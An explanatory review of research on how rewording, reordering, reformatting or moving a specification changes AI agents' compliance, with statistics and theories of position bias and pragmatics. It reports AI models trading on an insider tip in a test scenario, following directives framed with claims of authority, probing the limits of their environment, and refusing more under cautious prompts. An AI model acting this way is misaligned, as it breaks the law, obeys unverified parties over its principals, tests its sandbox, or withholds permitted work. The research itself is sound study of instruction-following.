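# How the wording, order and format of instructions change whether AI agents follow them

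## What it means to specify an agent's behaviour and to reword the specification

An AI agent is a language model (a program that continues text) that acts over several steps. It calls tools, which are software functions such as a web search, a database query or a payment form, then reads the results and produces its next action. Developers tell an agent how to behave through a behavioural specification, a text in ordinary prose that sets out the agent's goals and rules, which of them take priority, and how much risk the agent should accept.

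A developer can reword a specification with synonyms, list its rules in another order, add headings or put the text in a different file, and a person would usually read the result as the same instruction. Language models have often responded differently after such changes. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only formatting, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering style, in prompts for classification tasks. The accuracy of one model, Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That model is old and was answering short questions, so the figure doesn't estimate the effect on a 2026 agent, but it showed that the effect of a prompt's form needs to be measured.

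### What an agent reads

The model receives its instructions in the same input as everything else, one long text called the context. The software around the model assembles this text at each step, and the model continues from there. The context includes the system prompt, which the developer places before the conversation and the model's maker has trained it to treat as standing instructions. It also includes descriptions of the tools, the user's message, the contents of any configuration files, and the model's earlier steps with the result of every tool call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, notes in its engineering advice that an agent running in a loop keeps generating material that could matter for the next step. A four-sentence specification can end up followed by hundreds of pages of search results and order forms.

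The place of a sentence in the context can determine how much it counts. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, OpenAI ranks instructions by the message that carries them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from the application developer, then those from the user, while tool results have no authority of their own. If two messages of the same rank conflict, the later one wins. (OpenAI keeps the label "system message" for its own text, so what most people call the system prompt is a "developer message" in its terms.)

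Configuration files complicate this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, looks for files named CLAUDE.md, in which a team writes down its conventions. According to Anthropic's support pages, the software delivers the main ones as a user message directly after the system prompt. Anthropic's documentation says they load from the broadest scope to the most specific, so a project's instructions come after the user's personal ones. A file in a subdirectory loads only when the agent reads something there, and Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* adds that the software drops it when condensing a long session to save space. The model may therefore not see an instruction even when its file is in the right folder.

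Because a specification can be written in many places, its parts can also conflict. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes transcripts of the company's own sessions in which a single request contained conflicting messages from the system prompt, the team's files and the user, such as "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments".

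### Prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering

Steering methods move a model toward a chosen behaviour, and they fall into three families. Prompting puts a specification of the behaviour into the context. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the behaviour, which changes its weights, the numbers that training sets, so the behaviour need not depend on any text in the context. In activation steering, a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it runs, to push the output toward, say, caution. This changes neither the weights nor the text.

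Someone still has to put into words what the training examples or the vector should achieve. OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec, and it writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that "Be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure".

None of these methods guarantees that an agent will comply. For things that must never happen, Anthropic recommends ordinary code that inspects each tool call and can block it. For example, a payment system that rejects every order above $500 will do so however the prompt is worded.

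### One specification, four changes

Suppose a firm runs an agent that orders office supplies, with this specification in its system prompt:

> Buy the items that staff request at the lowest total cost. Do not spend more than $500 on any order. Avoid risk when you choose a supplier. If these instructions conflict, the spending limit comes first.

The specification has a goal, a spending limit, a risk attitude and a priority statement, which is a sentence establishing which instruction the agent should follow when two conflict.

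To make a **paraphrase**, the developer rewrites the specification: "Order what staff ask for as cheaply as possible overall. Keep every order at $500 or less. Be cautious in your choice of supplier. Where two of these instructions conflict, the limit on spending wins." The new wording is meant to keep the requirements the same, which takes some care. For example, "Keep every order under $500" may sound equivalent, but it forbids an order of exactly $500.

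The developer can reorder the instructions, putting the spending limit first and the goal third, without changing any sentence. The rules stay the same because the priority statement names the rule that takes precedence. If the developer had written "earlier instructions take precedence" instead, the same reordering would have produced a different specification.

**Reformatting** a specification can mean turning its sentences into a bulleted list under headings, putting a limit in capitals, or converting the text into JSON, a notation for labelled values that programs exchange. Converting it into JSON can also change its authority. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted text and anything in JSON, XML or YAML has no authority by default, and the model should treat instructions inside it as information. A developer who puts the whole specification in JSON therefore gives the model no instructions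 it has to follow by default. OpenAI also suggests recording the limits of an agent's task in a semi-structured record with fields such as `max_cost`. Under the Model Spec, those limits bind the model only if something with authority, such as a plain sentence outside the record, tells the model to obey them.

**Moving.** Finally, a writer can move the text unchanged into the user's message, a configuration file, a tool description or a document that the agent opens. For an OpenAI model, moving text from the developer's message to the user's lowers its authority, which matters when the two messages conflict. Moving it into a web page that the agent fetches removes its authority altogether. The authority of text in files is less clear. OpenAI expects a coding agent to follow an AGENTS file (a project's instructions for agents) because the user has implicitly delegated authority to it, even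 though the text arrives as a tool result.

The last two changes can thus alter what the maker wants the model to do without removing any words from the four sentences. If the purchasing agent ignores its spending limit after such a move, the model may be working as intended.

### When two wordings are the same instruction

"Avoid risk" and "never take a risk" sound similar but specify different behaviour. Suppose an agent can order chairs from a familiar supplier for $480 or from an unknown one for $390 with a money-back guarantee. An agent told to avoid risk might reasonably take the cheaper offer, since the guarantee covers most of the danger. An agent told never to take a risk could not, and on a strict reading could not order from the familiar supplier either, because any delivery may come late. An agent that buys less under the second wording has therefore read it correctly, and an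 experimenter would be wrong to count the difference as a fault of the model.

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, calls two phrases, sentences or longer texts paraphrases if they mean the same thing, however much their vocabulary and grammar differ. His examples show that whether one word can replace another depends on context. "My chihuahua is sick" and "my dog is sick" usually mean the same thing, but disliking chihuahuas does not mean disliking dogs. The implication between the two risk instructions also runs only one way. Someone who never takes a risk avoids risk, but someone who avoids risk may still sometimes take one. Shared vocabulary is not a reliable sign of shared meaning, since deleting one "not" reverses what a sentence means while keeping nearly all of its words.

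A usable test is to ask whether a careful human employee, who knows the job and the house rules, would act differently on the two texts in any situation the agent is likely to meet. OpenAI similarly asks models to behave like a "conscientious employee". Anthropic used to tell Claude Code to write no comments in code by default, and now tells it to write code that resembles the surrounding code and to "match its comment density". In a heavily commented project, an employee would leave comments out under the first rule and write many under the second, so the second is a new instruction on the same subject. The employee has to know the house rules because, in cases like JSON, a reader who had never seen the Model Spec would notice no difference between the texts.

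Careful people disagree, though, about whether two instructions ask for the same task, and how often they disagree depends on how one counts. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) had three researchers independently judge 328 pairs of agent instructions before any agents were run. A majority judged that the two instructions asked for the same task in 98.8% of pairs, but all three agreed on this in only 88.1%. The authors then reviewed the 39 disputed pairs. They accepted 30, found eight ambiguous about which object they meant, and rejected one borderline case in which "fork" had become "tine".

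Automatic checks take less work but are harder to interpret. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies prompts that tell a model how to grade text. Its paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.93 on a standard measure that compares numerical representations of sentences, well above the customary threshold of 0.80. Human annotators gave an average of 76 out of 100 when asked whether two prompts required the same evaluation task. The paper counts that as high agreement, and it may be, but the prompts could still differ in ways that the similarity score doesn't capture. Spot checks can also miss errors. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a model rewrote 285 prompts, 262 of which remained in the test. The authors inspected 50 rewrites and found no change of meaning, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, or about 15 of the 262.

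Sclar and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only prompt formats. They wrote a formal grammar of formats and counted two as equivalent only if the same rule generated both and the labels (such as "Passage") were identical. Few people would dispute that such formats are equivalent, but the definition covers punctuation and layout and not synonyms, let alone attitudes to risk.

The result of the employee test also depends on which situations one considers. "Under $500" and "$500 or less" differ only for an order that costs exactly $500. Employees may also take a limit in capital letters as a hint about what the writer cares about most, and pragmatic theories of wording start from this kind of inference. No test will settle all of these questions, and OpenAI lists ambiguities "where different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior" among the regular reasons for revising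 its own specification.

### Compliance rate, noise and spread

The compliance rate is the share of runs, or of actions within runs, in which the agent does what the specification requires. The two rates can differ widely. If an agent places ten orders in every run and one of them breaks the spending limit, it complies in 90% of its actions but in none of its runs.

Someone also has to decide what counts as compliance. The order log shows whether an agent kept to the spending limit, but deciding whether it followed "avoid risk" takes judgement. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each with a brief note on what compliance would mean in that case. A grading model scored each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.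 Scoring each response five times reduces the effect of variation in the grader's scores, but it doesn't test whether the model would respond the same way on another run.

That second kind of variation, run-to-run noise, is the difference between repeated runs of one model on exactly the same text. Most measurements of it in agents concern task success, but the problem is the same for compliance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a set of software-repair tasks. The success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Some noise remained even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to make a model choose its most probable continuation every time.

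A steady average can hide a lot of variation between runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs of one configuration. Yet of the 32 test cases, 15 passed every time, one failed every time and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. An experiment that used only one of those 16 cases would have seen its result change between runs. The amount of variation also depends on the model. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), the coding agent Codex diagnosed system failures in three passes and scored 62%, 69% and 76% with a weaker model, but between 86.7% and 87.8% with a stronger one.

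Suppose that the purchasing agent complies in 14 of 20 runs (70%) under wording A and in 11 of 20 (55%) under wording B. This difference could easily be due to chance. If both wordings had the same true rate of 62.5%, a gap of three runs or more would still appear in about four of every ten such comparisons. The usual error bars rest on a normal approximation that needs many independent observations, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range of 48% to 85% for A's true rate and 34% to 74% for B's. With 200 runs each and the same percentages, chance would produce such a gap in only about two comparisons in a thousand. Even then, the gap should be called a fault only if the runs cover a fair variety of orders and A and B pass the employee test.

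Spread is the highest compliance rate minus the lowest over a set of wordings, in percentage points, so for A and B it is 15. Sclar and colleagues used the same measure for accuracy and found a median of 7.5 points across their models and tasks, with ten formats per task. They regarded this as a lower bound, because trying more formats can only widen the range. However, running each wording too few times inflates the spread. Ten wordings with the same true compliance rate of 62.5%, tried 20 times each, would show an average spread of around 33 points from noise alone. Wording variance is the variation across paraphrases that remains after removing this noise, and estimating it requires running each wording more than once.

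## Theories of why wording, order and position matter

There are four main explanations for why an agent's compliance changes when a developer rewords, reorders or moves its specification. All four can be true of one model at once, but each predicts that some changes will matter and others won't, so experiments can help tell them apart.

### Learned association

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. In that text, people carried out requests phrased in some ways, and argued with or ignored requests phrased in others. If the model has learned these patterns, it will comply more often when a request uses wording that people usually complied with than when it uses a rarer synonym.

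Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a mathematical form to a closely related idea. They treat the context as evidence about which "concept" applies, meaning a pattern of behaviour, such as a persona, that the model learned in pretraining. For a concept c, its absence c′ and a context x:

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

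The left side is the log-odds of the behaviour after the model has processed the context. The first term on the right is the model's prior inclination, and the second measures how much better the text fits the behaviour than its absence. Two paraphrases can require the same thing but differ in the second term if people more often write one of them when others go on to comply.

Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z), which is an S-shaped curve. Suppose a rewording adds 1 to the log-odds of compliance. If the model was equally likely to comply or not (z = 0), the probability of compliance rises from 50% to 73%. If it was already likely to comply (z = 4), the probability rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Even that small rise can matter for an agent, because over ten independent decisions it increases the chance of complying every time from about 83% to about 94%.

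To test their model, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, then asked it yes-or-no questions. As the number of examples grew, the share of answers that fitted the persona rose slowly, then steeply around the halfway point, then levelled off. Their equation predicted results it had not been fitted to, with an average correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that the effect of context adds up in log-odds. However, they varied the number of examples, not the phrasing of an instruction, so applying the result to paraphrases is an extrapolation.

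If unusual but clear wordings worked as well as stock phrases, that would be evidence against the learned-association account. This is hard to check because the makers of the largest models don't publish their training text.

### Pragmatics

Pragmatics is the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. For example, someone who writes a spending limit in capitals hints that it matters. On this account, a good reader should respond to such hints, so an agent is sometimes right to respond differently to different wordings. Changes that carry no hint should have no effect, so any effect they do have is evidence against the account.

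Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, tested whether social cues change which of two instructions a model follows. They wrote 50 pairs of harmless but incompatible instructions, such as summarising the benefits of renewable energy in bullet points only or in a single paragraph without any. They put both instructions in one user message and placed one of 400 short prefixes before the second. The prefixes added social context but no information about the task, and represented 13 strategies in four groups: appeals to rank, to social obligations, to emotion, and to a story or hypothetical setting. Each pair appeared in both orders, and a separate model classified the responses. The researchers checked 200 classifications by hand and agreed with all of them.

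Without a prefix, the five models tried to satisfy both directives in 75% to 97% of cases. With a prefix, they followed only the framed directive in 27% (Mistral-7B) to 64% (one of two Qwen models) of cases. The models also largely agreed on which of the 13 strategies worked best, with a Kendall's W of 0.84, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Appeals to reciprocity, claims of authority and direct commands to prioritise ranked highest, while hypotheticals and appeals to what others do ranked lowest.

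Some of this effect came from inserting any text at all. When Geng and colleagues used nonsense of similar length as a control, the Qwen models followed the second directive in 42.1% of cases and sometimes copied the nonsense into their answers as a heading. Pragmatics doesn't explain this well. But meaningful prefixes raised compliance with the framed directive in all five models, by 43% to 233% relative to the nonsense, so their content mattered too.

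The agreement between models is weaker evidence for pragmatics than it looks. Models trained on similar text would also agree if they had merely learned which phrases tend to come before obedience, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity comes from human writing. They also found large differences between prefixes within a strategy, although these were meant to convey the same kind of cue. A reader who responded only to the writer's intent should show smaller differences. Responding to these cues also isn't always desirable. An employee might reasonably do an urgent task first, but shouldn't accept a stranger's claim to be the boss.

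### Architecture

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. At each layer, every position in the text holds a list of numbers. Attention updates these numbers by mixing in information from other positions. A causal mask restricts each position to information from itself and earlier positions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as turning a fully connected graph of tokens into a one-way graph. A residual connection adds attention's output to the numbers the position already held, so some of the position's own information passes through unchanged. Most models also use a position encoding, which lets attention depend on where tokens are.

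*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) gives the simplest derivation of a position bias. It starts with an untrained model, whose random parameters don't favor any token. Position i therefore averages evenly over itself and every earlier position, with a weight of 1/i on each. In a text of four tokens, the last position takes 25% from each token.

In the second layer, the last position again averages all four positions, but each position now holds an average of the tokens up to that point. Token 1 makes up all of position 1, half of position 2, a third of position 3 and a quarter of position 4, so its share of the result is ¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼), or 52%. Token 4 appears only in position 4, where it makes up a quarter, so its share is ¼ × ¼, or 6%.

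Next comes the residual connection. Let each layer take a fraction α of its output from the average and keep 1 − α of what the position already held. With α = ½ and two layers, a quarter of the information skips both averages, half goes through one of them and a quarter goes through both. Token 4's share becomes ¼ × 100% + ½ × 25% + ¼ × 6%, or 39%. The same sum for the other tokens gives a U-shape:

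| Influence on the last position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, no residual | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, no residual | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Two layers, with residual (α = ½) | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Chowdhury considers a long text and a model with H layers, and writes x for a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without residual connections, the density of influence at x is (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H−1)!. With one layer, this density is the same at every position, but with two or more it grows without limit towards the start. The residual connections add a separate spike of size (1 − α)^H at the last token.

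Chowdhury compared the theory with a 24-layer Qwen2 model before any training, by measuring how strongly a small change at each position would affect the output. The predicted and measured rankings of the positions were almost identical (a correlation of 0.99), and removing the position encoding barely changed the result. The trained model still showed the U-shape, but with sharp spikes, which lined up with the boundaries when he joined excerpts from different documents. If headings and separators in a prompt have a similar effect, reformatting could change the influence of the sentences next to them.

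However, a constant α describes trained models poorly. With α = ½ and 24 layers, the spike at the end would hold only about one part in 17 million of the total influence. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, instead measured the balance between attention and residual in every layer of ten trained models. They scored each prediction by how far its influence would have to shift to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. Predictions using the measured balances were off by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.60 for a constant α of ½ and 0.62 without residuals. They also prove that a position encoding that favours nearby tokens strengthens the influence of recent text.

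*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a model without residual connections, the first token eventually takes all the influence as layers are added. Real models don't behave like this, and Herasimchyk and colleagues explain why they need not. In their model, the first token takes all the influence only if the attention weights add up to infinity over infinitely many layers.

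None of this research measures whether models follow instructions. Chowdhury doesn't claim that his measure of influence tracks a model's accuracy at finding information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to performance for future work. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the right label among eight items and tested their accuracy. When the answer was equally likely to be anywhere in the training data, deeper networks favoured early items. Accuracy was U-shaped only when the training data had put the answer first or last. So models probably also learn some position effects from their training data, and different training might reduce them.

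If the architectural account is right, a rule in the user's first message should lose influence during a long agent run, while the same rule in the system prompt should hold up better. The system prompt stays at the start of the context, but the user's first message begins near the end and moves towards the middle as tool results are added after it. If agents followed a rule equally often wherever it was placed, for example in experiments that move instructions within a configuration file, that would suggest the bias has little practical importance. The derivation also deals only with position, so it can't explain why two paraphrases of the same length and in the same place would differ in their effect.

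### Underspecification

Sometimes a specification doesn't settle what the agent should do, and small cues then decide it. The purchasing agent's instructions put the spending limit first, but don't rank low cost against avoiding risk. The agent could justify buying either the unknown supplier's chairs at $390 or the familiar one's at $480, and a synonym or a change of order may change its choice. The spending limit does settle what to do with a $600 order. This account therefore predicts that the agent's decisions will vary widely across wordings for the chairs, but little for the $600 order.

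In an experiment by Geng and colleagues, prefixes averaging only eight words moved models from attempting both conflicting directives to choosing one. In preliminary tests, framing the second directive produced about nine times as much variance in compliance as framing the first, so a cue's effect also depended on the order. But all 50 pairs of directives were incompatible by design, and the messages didn't specify which directive took priority, so the experiment provides little evidence about specifications that do resolve their conflicts.

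If underspecification is the main cause, the effects of wording and order should shrink in experiments that state which instruction takes priority. Large effects in tasks without any conflict would count against this explanation, and there is already some evidence of them. Sclar and colleagues found formatting effects in classification tasks with known answers, so underspecification can't be the whole explanation, at least for older models.

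### Prompting as a form of activation steering

Each of these accounts leaves open how a changed word produces a different action inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, approach this by treating a prompt as activation steering that the model carries out on itself. They first generate a response with an instruction in the prompt. They then run the same response through the model without the instruction and subtract one set of activations from the other:

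activations with the instruction = activations without it + Δ

The equation holds for any prompt by definition, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that Δ varies between tokens, with prompts changing the activations strongly at some and barely at others. In their examples, the effect was strongest at sentence markers and at branching points, where the response could turn towards or away from the intended trait. Common methods of activation steering, by contrast, add the same vector, at the same strength, to every token.

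Instructions with the same purpose also produced different values of Δ. One experiment tested five instructions that were meant to be equivalent, all for one trait in Llama-3.2-3B. From the tenth layer on, swapping one instruction for another changed the activations more than replacing the prompt with a steering method trained to imitate it. Paraphrases can therefore produce different activations even when their outputs look alike.

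This may explain why one word can have a large effect. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering vectors, like examples in the prompt, add to the log-odds of a behaviour. A word that slightly changes Δ makes little difference where one continuation is far more likely than the others. At a branching point, the same small change can decide which supplier the agent names. The agent then places the order, the confirmation enters its context, and every later step builds on it. Neither paper traced a single word through to an agent's action, so this chain is plausible but not established.

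Δ can only be simplified so far. Heyman and Vandeputte imitated personality traits well using a single direction per layer with a varying strength, but this method failed for several types of formatting instruction. It also can't represent a value that changes from case to case, such as the number of sections a response should have. A $500 spending limit contains such a value, so results about personas may not carry over to it.

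### What each account predicts

| Pattern | Learned association | Pragmatics | Architecture | Underspecification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of equal length in the same place differ in compliance | Yes, in favour of familiar phrasings | Only if one hints at importance or intent | No | Only where the text leaves a conflict open |
| A cue about importance has more effect than nonsense of the same length | Yes, if such cues usually come before obedience | Yes | No | Yes, in open conflicts |
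| Nonsense text changes which instruction the model follows | Possibly | No | Slightly, by shifting positions | Yes, in open conflicts |
| Reordering rules changes compliance | Yes, if order mattered in the training text | Yes, if order suggests importance | Yes | Only without a priority statement |
| A rule loses force in the middle of a long context | Yes, if the training data favoured the ends | No | Yes | No |
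| A priority statement shrinks the effects of wording and order | Not necessarily | Partly, by making the writer's intent explicit | No | Yes |

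## Experiments that paraphrase an agent's instructions

The most direct way to test these accounts is to reword an instruction without moving it, then run the model again. Several teams have done this since 2025. Their results range from no detectable change to changes of almost 90 percentage points, partly because the teams reworded very different things.

### Instructions that leave the choice open

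Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave agents the working files of a public service, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's ward plans, and up to 50 turns to list, read and write files. Most of their system prompts named no task, including "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." In 1,800 runs with such prompts, ten models read the records in 96.9% of them but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%.

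To check whether this depended on the exact sentences, they wrote two rewordings of each of these two prompts. For example, "Do what you want." became "Do whatever you would like to do." and "It is entirely up to you what you do." They first tried the rewordings in an 80-run pilot with two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, in an environment without any records. The models' general behaviour stayed the same, but one model's boundary probing (turns in which an agent tests the limits of its environment, for example by trying to load blocked software) fell from about three turns per run to almost none.

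They then collected 320 runs across four scenarios, with ten runs for each combination of model, rewording and scenario. Each model kept producing the same kind of outcome, but how often it did so varied a lot. Llama's files contained only filler text, while Qwen's contained facts that matched the records. Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs. In the education scenario, Qwen wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all of them under the other.

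If the two rewordings had the same true rate, chance would produce that last gap, 0 out of 10 against 10 out of 10, in fewer than one comparison in 50,000. Llama's results in the governance scenario are much weaker evidence that wording matters. The model produced something in 53% of runs under "Do what you want." and in 80% and 100% under the two rewordings, but when Kozachek and Srivastava later repeated the original prompt with the same 15 random seeds, the rate was 100%. Repeating identical text had changed the result as much as any rewording did. Run-to-run noise alone would rarely produce so large a gap (8 runs out of 15 against all 15), so something else may have changed between the two batches, such as how the provider ran the model. But they repeated the test for ten models, which makes one such gap less surprising.

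An agent can't disobey "Do what you want.", so this experiment measures how often different behaviours occur, not compliance. The underspecification account also predicts that rewording will change behaviour most for a prompt like this, because it leaves almost everything open. Kozachek and Srivastava also tested a prompt that explicitly asked for a short summary of the files, and 86.0% of runs with it produced something. They didn't reword that prompt, so their results don't show whether rewording a clearer instruction would change behaviour less.

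### Changed names and changed facts

Wording also has large effects when one of the options is plainly illegal. In *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, published through the Aithos Foundation, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) put seven models in the role of a trading agent at a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger and adds that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered a trade based on it. Henselmans and Prinzhorn took the scenario from earlier work by Scheurer and colleagues, wrote 36 formulations of it and ran each one 300 times. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model trades on the tip.

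For Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Mistral-Small-3.2, the gap between the highest and lowest violation rates across formulations was 70 to 88 percentage points. Noise accounts for little of this, because with 300 runs per formulation, 36 formulations with the same true rate would show an average gap of about 12 points at most. Changes to wording and grammar had larger effects than changes to punctuation or layout. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 had violation rates near zero with every formulation.

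It is less clear how many of the 36 formulations are paraphrases. Aithos' longer account of the experiment, *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, includes an excerpt from one full rewrite. In that version, the stock has lost 8% instead of 7%, the merger is now an acquisition that the company will announce "tomorrow", and the trading agent is named Gekko instead of Alpha. Gordon Gekko is the corrupt financier in the film *Wall Street*, so a model could take the name as a hint about the character it should play. The word "tomorrow" also makes the decision more urgent. An employee shouldn't break the law in either version, but they describe different situations.

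The clearest result came from changing the company's name. Llama's violation rate was 43.0% when it worked for Meridian Partners, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. The names refer to different firms, so they aren't paraphrases of each other, but they do pass the employee test because the law on insider trading is the same at all four. The difference is therefore a fault in the model, but the model is reacting to an irrelevant fact about the situation, and the experiment would have found this even if the wording of every rule had stayed the same. Learned associations could explain the difference if some of the names appear more often in stories about reckless firms, but nobody has tested this.

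The original wording of the scenario also produced more violations than the average reformulation in all four models that ever made the trade (the fourth was Qwen3-235B). Aithos suggests that the rewrites may have removed subtle cues, or that the models may have encountered the published scenario in training and learned to imitate the behaviour it describes. If the second explanation is right, part of the spread comes from the models' familiarity with this text and wouldn't occur with a company's private instructions.

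The three stable models might be too unlikely to make the trade for a rewording to matter. Suppose a model breaks the law in 0.1% of runs. A rewording that adds 1 to the log-odds would raise this to only about 0.3%, which adds less than one violation on average in 300 runs. A rewording three times as strong would raise the rate to 2%, or six violations, which the experiment would probably have detected. The result therefore rules out very strong effects in these models but not moderate ones. That may be all a developer needs for this scenario, but it is weak evidence of how the same models would respond to rewording where their choice is less certain. Aithos also cautions that refusing this one trade doesn't establish general robustness.

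### Rewrites that keep every fact

The rewrites in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* stayed much closer to the original. Each question describes one event that endangers an object but barely affects a person or animal. In one, steady rain falls on a watercolour painting and on a dog in its waterproof coat, and the model has to decide which to move under an awning first. One model rewrote every question, with instructions to keep all facts and numbers and leave the two options in the same order. Two other models checked the rewrites, and the authors dropped any that either checker rejected.

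Four models answered each of the 262 remaining rewrites four times. The share of answers that put the person or animal first fell from 14.7% to 11.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, rose from 17.4% to 19.5% for GLM 5.3 Flash and fell from 16.7% to 15.7% for Kimi K3. All three changes were small enough to be due to chance. For Jev 1.13, the share fell from 78.6% to 73.0%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 10, so a large effect is still possible.

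The content of the reasoning mattered a lot more. In another experiment, inserting a sentence in models' reasoning that gave people or animals priority over property raised the share of answers that favored people or animals by 19 to 38 points. When models had written such a sentence themselves, replacing it with a neutral one lowered the share by 10 to 15 points in three Qwen models, while paraphrasing it didn't have the same effect.

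These results are compatible with those of Henselmans and Prinzhorn, because the two designs measure different things. The protection study used only one rewrite of each question and averaged the results over all questions. If rewording raised the rate by 30 points on half the questions and lowered it by 30 on the other half, the average wouldn't change. Henselmans and Prinzhorn tested many versions of a single scenario, which shows how much results vary with wording, but only for that scenario. Measuring this variation across situations would take several rewordings of each of many scenarios.

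In the protection study, the models also gave only one answer to a hypothetical question. They had no tools, and their system prompt was "Answer the user's question." An agent that acts over dozens of steps has more opportunities to go wrong.

### Which words matter

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* tested agents in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An agent receives an instruction such as "put a book in sidetable" and carries it out through actions such as opening drawers and picking things up. The standard instructions come from only 12 templates. The paper reworded 226 instructions in 29 ways, changing how they phrase the request ("could you put a book in the sidetable?"), what they call the objects ("put a novel in the end table"), or both. Success rates fell by between 21% and 52% of their original value,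 depending on the model.

Most of the loss came from changing the names of objects. One of the agents, GiGPO-7B, is a Qwen model trained on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It succeeded in 89.2% of tasks when the object names stayed the same. Adding a word to the names, as in "hardcover book", lowered its success rate only slightly, to 86.8%, but replacing them with synonyms lowered it to 12.1%.

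The trained 7-billion-parameter models still knew what the words meant. When given a full list of object labels, they matched synonyms to the right label in nearly 80% of cases. During a task, however, trained agents that could see the right object picked it up at only 20% to 56% of steps if the instruction used a synonym, compared with over 90% if it used the original label. Some hesitation is reasonable, because an agent that has to find a novel and sees a book can't rule out that an unopened drawer contains something labelled "novel".

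Changes to the rest of the sentence usually did little damage. In ScienceWorld, the study's second simulation, agents scored 50.9 with the original instructions and between 50.4 and 52.2 when only the phrasing of the action changed. With synonyms for the objects, they scored 29.9. In ALFWorld, however, rewording an instruction as a question or hint did more damage. For example, the instruction to put a book in the sidetable became "is the book in the sidetable yet?" Someone who answered "no" and did nothing would arguably have understood that question correctly.

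ALFWorld measures whether an agent completes a task, not whether it follows a rule, but the same problem could affect rule-following. Suppose the purchasing agent's specification limits what it may spend on an "order", while its tools call the same thing a "requisition". The agent could know the words are synonyms and still fail to apply the limit.

Rewording also reversed some rankings. On the standard instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the PPO method beat one trained with the GRPO method by 10.2 points. On the reworded instructions, that lead disappeared and the PPO model trailed by 1.1 points, a gap too small to show that GRPO is better.

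### Caution and discrimination

When a rewording reduces violations, the model may have become better at recognising forbidden actions or just less willing to act. In the insider-trading experiment, a wording that made the model refuse every trade would get a perfect score, because there is no matching scenario in which the trade is legal. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between these explanations.

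Signal detection theory, a statistical method that psychologists use to study decisions, separates the two. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The first quantity, d′, measures how well the model tells unsafe requests from safe ones. The second, c, measures how reluctant it is to refuse, so a lower c means more caution. Suppose a model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones, and a new prompt raises these figures to 90% and 20%. Its d′ is 2.12 in both cases, while c falls from 0.22 to −0.22. The new prompt makes the model more cautious without making it better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

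Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this method to 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompts with different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. After accounting for the other factors, the prompt family explained about 29% of the remaining variation in response bias (c) but only 8% of that in discriminability (d′). All 13 models were more cautious when prompts emphasised refusing than when they emphasised answering.

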